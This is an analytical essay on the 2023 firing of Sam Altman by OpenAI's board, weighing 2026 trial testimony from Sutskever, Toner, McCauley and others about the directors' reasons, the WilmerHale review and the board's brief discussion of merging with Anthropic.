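Sutskever seems to have revised his estimate of the harm that removing Altman would do, but not his opinion of Altman. He told the jury that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Zvi similarly argues that Sutskever and Murati regretted an attempt that failed, and might not have regretted one that succeeded. He thinks it would have succeeded if they had explained their reasons to the staff from the start.

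That is plausible but hard to know. The employees were being asked to give up a leader many of them liked, and perhaps a lot of money, for reasons nobody would describe. Murati was best placed to describe them, though Sutskever could have spoken up too. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that "she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

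### "Consistent with the mission"

Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying with "something to the effect of that it is consistent", her best-known remark from that weekend, and he thought she had put it even more directly. He did not remember his reaction. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

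Toner's public statement after leaving the board counts against hearing the remark as indifference to the company, or even as a wish to see it gone. She wrote on X that the directors were "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and had acted to protect their ability to supervise the company, as quoted by Fortune (2023), though she was explaining the firing rather than the remark.

So does OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors' duty was to the stated mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that nonprofits have no owners and that their directors must serve the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). On that view, destroying the company could in principle serve the mission. It might not have done so in November 2023, because if most of the staff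 had followed Altman to Microsoft, the same people would have been building the same technology with no nonprofit board above them. Sutskever's "no" therefore looks right, although Toner's principle was sound.

### The directors' reasons

Toner told the court that the firing had no single cause and that the directors described the problem as "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to The Verge (2026), she also accused him of manipulating the board's processes. She said the starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns, but several of her examples did not depend on him or Murati.

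One was the startup fund. Other guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked, so he emailed Altman and the board to find out. The directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Another was Hurd's campaign. Toner testified that Altman proposed giving it several hundred thousand dollars while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. The three independent directors objected and Altman dropped the idea, so the episode shows poor judgement about the board's independence more than deceit.

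McCauley's testimony was similar. She told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reports, and that they were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. In her deposition a lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had played a part in the decision:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board
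- his claim that the safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without safety board review
- his failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release
- his misrepresentation of her views about Toner
- his misrepresentation of the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo

The lawyer supplied the wording, so her agreement is weaker evidence than a list she had drawn up unprompted would be. She was more careful about the safety expert, saying that the failed search "exacerbated our concerns".

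### The WilmerHale review and Bret Taylor

WilmerHale reached a conclusion more favourable to Altman. Its best-known line is that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but its findings were less favourable to him than that line suggests. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, and the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust. The firm found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

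Very little conduct would *require* a board to fire its chief executive, so this standard was easy for Altman to meet. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot tell which of the directors' allegations the law firm believed. Zilis told the jury that this was her greatest concern about the aftermath. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was "too removed" to judge the integrity of their work. He had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw it.

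McCauley did doubt Taylor. She said in her deposition that Altman had earlier proposed him for the board. She also recalled that Taylor had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him. Raising it was to Taylor's credit, but the acquaintance makes him an odd choice to oversee an inquiry into Altman.

Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, testified on the same day as Sutskever. According to WIRED, he said Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" and had exceeded his expectations. He gave the example of a 2024 deal with Reddit, in which Altman owns shares. Altman had recused himself from approving it, though he did step in to calm the negotiations. Taylor has observed Altman closely for longer than most outsiders have, but only since the firing. Altman may have behaved better after that because he trusted the board or because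 the firing had frightened him.

### Was it about AI safety?

In December 2023 Fortune described effective altruism, a movement whose members often urge caution about advanced AI, as apparently central to the clash. Zvi disagrees. He argues that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and was about lying and ordinary management problems, and that Altman's side later made the safety movement a scapegoat. Sutskever's testimony supports him, since the memo's main charges were about how Altman treated his executives, and Sutskever had thought Toner's paper close to improper.

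But four of McCauley's six incidents involve safety oversight. In three, the complaint was about what Altman had said, or failed to say, about whether a model had been through review. The fourth was the deadlocked search for a new director. The candidates included the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, and Toner testified that Altman "contributed" significantly to the deadlock, generally proposing people with a commercial startup background instead.

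The directors worried that they could not rely on Altman to tell them whether safety reviews had taken place, at a time when, as McCauley put it, the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". This evidence does not show that they thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or wanted OpenAI to build more slowly. Zvi is therefore right about the motive, but "ordinary business issues" understates it, because a chief executive who misleads a board about safety reviews creates a safety problem even if every model turns out to be harmless.

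## Did OpenAI's board seriously consider merging with Anthropic?

Over the weekend of 18–19 November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's directors discussed replacing him with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and merging the two companies. Sutskever and Toner have both confirmed under oath that the directors discussed a merger, but they disagree about Toner's part in the discussions and about how much the other directors liked the idea.

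### Sutskever's account

Eddy raised the subject right after her questions about the memo. She asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic that November. Sutskever said he had heard only speculation and had no direct confirmation. She then asked whether he knew of a proposal to merge, and he said he did.

Sutskever first dated the merger discussions to Saturday, then said they could have taken place on Saturday or Sunday but not Monday. By his account, Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and "take over its leadership". Sutskever then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, and remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic taking part. He said they were excited about the idea but described practical challenges. He believed these obstacles had ended the matter, and said the discussions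 had gone on "extremely briefly".

Sutskever took part in both calls, so this is better evidence than most of what he put in the memo. But he didn't know what the practical obstacles were, which is a little odd, since he had heard Anthropic raise them. The call may have been short, or he may have forgotten the details after two years.

Sutskever also did not know who had contacted whom. He said that either Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached Toner, and then that "they reached out with a proposal". Taken literally, "they" means Anthropic, but a minute earlier he had been unable to confirm any approach from Anthropic, so the word is weak evidence that Anthropic made first contact. Toner was OpenAI's contact in both of his versions, but the only basis he gave for this was that she had told the board about the proposal.

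Sutskever said he was "very unhappy about it". When Eddy asked why he had not wanted a merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." A possible reason is his old dispute with Amodei, which the memo describes, since a merger could have made Amodei his boss.

Sutskever said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was. When Eddy asked whether all of them were, Sutskever said only that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He could not say definitely whether anyone had argued for the merger, though he recalled Toner as the most supportive. Because he hated the idea, colleagues who only wanted to hear more might have sounded supportive to him.

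### Toner's denial

After the transcript came out, Toner wrote on X that "this part" of the deposition was false. In the post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she said she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that directors other than him had supported a merger.

On the first point, she contradicted a guess by Sutskever, who had admitted that he did not know how the contact began. She is the better witness on whether she arranged the call, but her denial is consistent with part of his account. She could have told the other directors about a proposal without setting up the call herself, for instance if one of them had made the contact and she was passing on the news.

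Toner and Sutskever directly contradict each other on the second point. Toner knows what she thought of a merger, but she and Sutskever were both judging D'Angelo's and McCauley's views from what those two said. She had probably spoken to them more often than he had.

She did not deny that the call took place, and her wording implies that it did. She did not say who had arranged it, or claim that the directors had refused to consider a merger. Marketing AI Institute quotes her without the passage she was answering, so it is hard to tell how much of Sutskever's account she meant by "this part".

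Toner's sworn testimony brings the two accounts closer together. Field and Lopatto report that in the video deposition the jury watched in May 2026, she said the board had discussed both a merger with Anthropic and Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", but their report does not make clear whether "it" was the merger or Amodei's appointment. If she meant the merger, she was open to it. That falls short of support but is close to Sutskever's "none were unsupportive", so the two may have been describing much the same conversation. If she meant only the appointment, their accounts differ more.

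Zvi considers Toner's correction "highly" credible but gives no reason. That seems right about the call, because she made a specific denial that several people, including D'Angelo, McCauley and the Amodeis, could have exposed if it were false. But she was not under oath when she posted it, and the story threatened her reputation by making her look as if she had tried to hand OpenAI to a competitor. There is less reason to believe her over Sutskever about the other directors' views.

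### Other evidence

Journalists learned of the approach within days. On 20 November 2023, The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* cited a person with direct knowledge who said the board had approached Amodei about a merger while trying to persuade him to replace Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter, who said Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. OpenAI would not comment, and D'Angelo did not immediately respond.

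According to both reports, then, OpenAI approached Anthropic, which counts against the idea that Anthropic saw a weakened rival and made a bid. Neither report names the director who made contact, so they don't help establish whether it was Toner. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters' two had only been briefed. Someone close to Anthropic would have had reason to prefer an account in which OpenAI proposed the merger and Amodei declined.

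The Information's version explains why a merger might have come up. Amodei could not easily take the top job at OpenAI without abandoning the company he had co-founded, and a merger would have let him run both. The report also helps reconcile two apparently contradictory accounts of how the talks ended. Reuters' sources said that Amodei declined, whereas Sutskever remembered excitement followed by obstacles. According to The Information, Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic, but it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to serious discussion. He may have refused to leave Anthropic but still considered a merger, or the "practical challenges" may have been a polite way of saying no.

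The board approached at least four people about the job, including Amodei. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* lists the others as Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub; Alex Wang, then head of Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, who accepted. She wrote that the merger idea "didn't get very far". The board gave Shear the job on Sunday, which fits Sutskever's recollection that the proposal did not come on Monday.

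Neither Anthropic nor the Amodeis seem to have publicly given their own account, and the evidence released in 2026 doesn't make up for this. The extracts Heath published from McCauley's deposition are about Altman's conduct and Taylor's independence, and Field and Lopatto's reports of her testimony don't mention a merger either. D'Angelo is not on Heath's list of the main witnesses whose depositions the court unsealed. The exhibits from the first days of the trial, as described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), mostly concern OpenAI's early years.

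No public evidence settles who arranged the call or whether McCauley and D'Angelo favoured a merger. An email or calendar invitation might show who arranged it, but finding out what the two directors thought of a merger would probably require their testimony.

### Toner's links to Anthropic

Earlier in the deposition, Eddy had asked Sutskever about personal connections linking Toner to Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism, to its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and to Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association with the foundation. He confirmed that Karnofsky and Amodei were married, and believed that Karnofsky had been associated with Anthropic "at least at some point". When Eddy said at one stage that Daniela Amodei was married to Dario, Sutskever corrected her. Eddy then moved on to Toner's October 2023 paper.

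Agnolucci called these questions irrelevant and a waste of time. Eddy disagreed but never said what she wanted to prove with them. The obvious inference is that Toner had divided loyalties, and perhaps that the directors fired Altman for Anthropic's benefit. That would have suited OpenAI because it would make the board's motives the problem rather than Altman's honesty.

One of the links, Karnofsky's to Anthropic, was weaker in 2023 than Eddy's question implied. He joined the company in January 2025, more than a year after the firing, according to an article quoted in *anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had also taken an interest in OpenAI. The Verge describes a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis passed on Altman's remark that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

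Even so, Toner arguably had a conflict of interest. People can favour an organisation they have no money in because they know and trust those who run it. Toner had praised Anthropic in print only weeks earlier, and Sutskever remembered her as the director most supportive of the merger. Amodei was not neutral either. *22nd November 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes a press report that a senior scientist who left OpenAI to form Anthropic, evidently Amodei, had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. A merger could have put him in charge of the company where that attempt had failed. A careful board would have asked every director about ties to Anthropic before speaking to him, and Sutskever did not say whether this one did.

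But the conflict of interest does not explain the firing well. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the merger came up, and the independent directors needed his vote. It would have been strange for a plan to deliver OpenAI to Anthropic to depend on him, since he strongly opposed the merger and had recently supported removing Toner from the board. The directors also approached at least three other candidates and hired one of them.

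Eddy also produced no evidence in the published pages that Toner had worked for Anthropic or held shares in it. The board's own test for an unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a developer of competing models. A former association with a foundation whose co-founder was married to one of Anthropic's leaders falls well short of that.

D'Angelo arguably had a more direct link to Anthropic. His company's Poe used Anthropic's models, and according to Heath, Toner said in her deposition that Altman had complained to D'Angelo about it. Poe also used OpenAI's models, so D'Angelo had business reasons to stay on good terms with both companies. But if indirect ties to Anthropic were enough to cast doubt on a director's motives, Eddy should have asked about D'Angelo's too, and she did not in the published pages.

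Toner's connections may have made her more willing than Sutskever to trust Amodei with OpenAI. That would matter for judging her view of the merger, but it does not explain why four directors, including Sutskever, had already voted to fire Altman. Zvi also thinks the merger talks were unrelated to the other events.

### How close was it?

Some press coverage made the merger sound much closer than Sutskever did. Marketing AI Institute wrote that the deposition "shows just how close the company came to merging" with Anthropic, and called the episode a "failed plot". It also wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as suggesting the merger, but he had said he did not know who made the first contact. Its explanation that the practical obstacles probably involved the companies' agreements with investors is a sensible guess, but Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were.

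The Information's report on the deposition was more careful, describing a "possible" merger that could "potentially" have put Amodei in charge. But it opened with Anthropic's excitement, which Sutskever had mentioned in the same sentence as the practical challenges.

"Plot" is the least accurate of these descriptions, because it implies that somebody planned the merger before the firing, whereas Sutskever testified that the proposal came after it. In the published testimony, he described one board call about the idea and one call with Anthropic, but did not mention a price, a draft agreement or a vote. The directors considered a merger seriously enough to speak to Anthropic's leaders about it, but there is no sign that they negotiated one.
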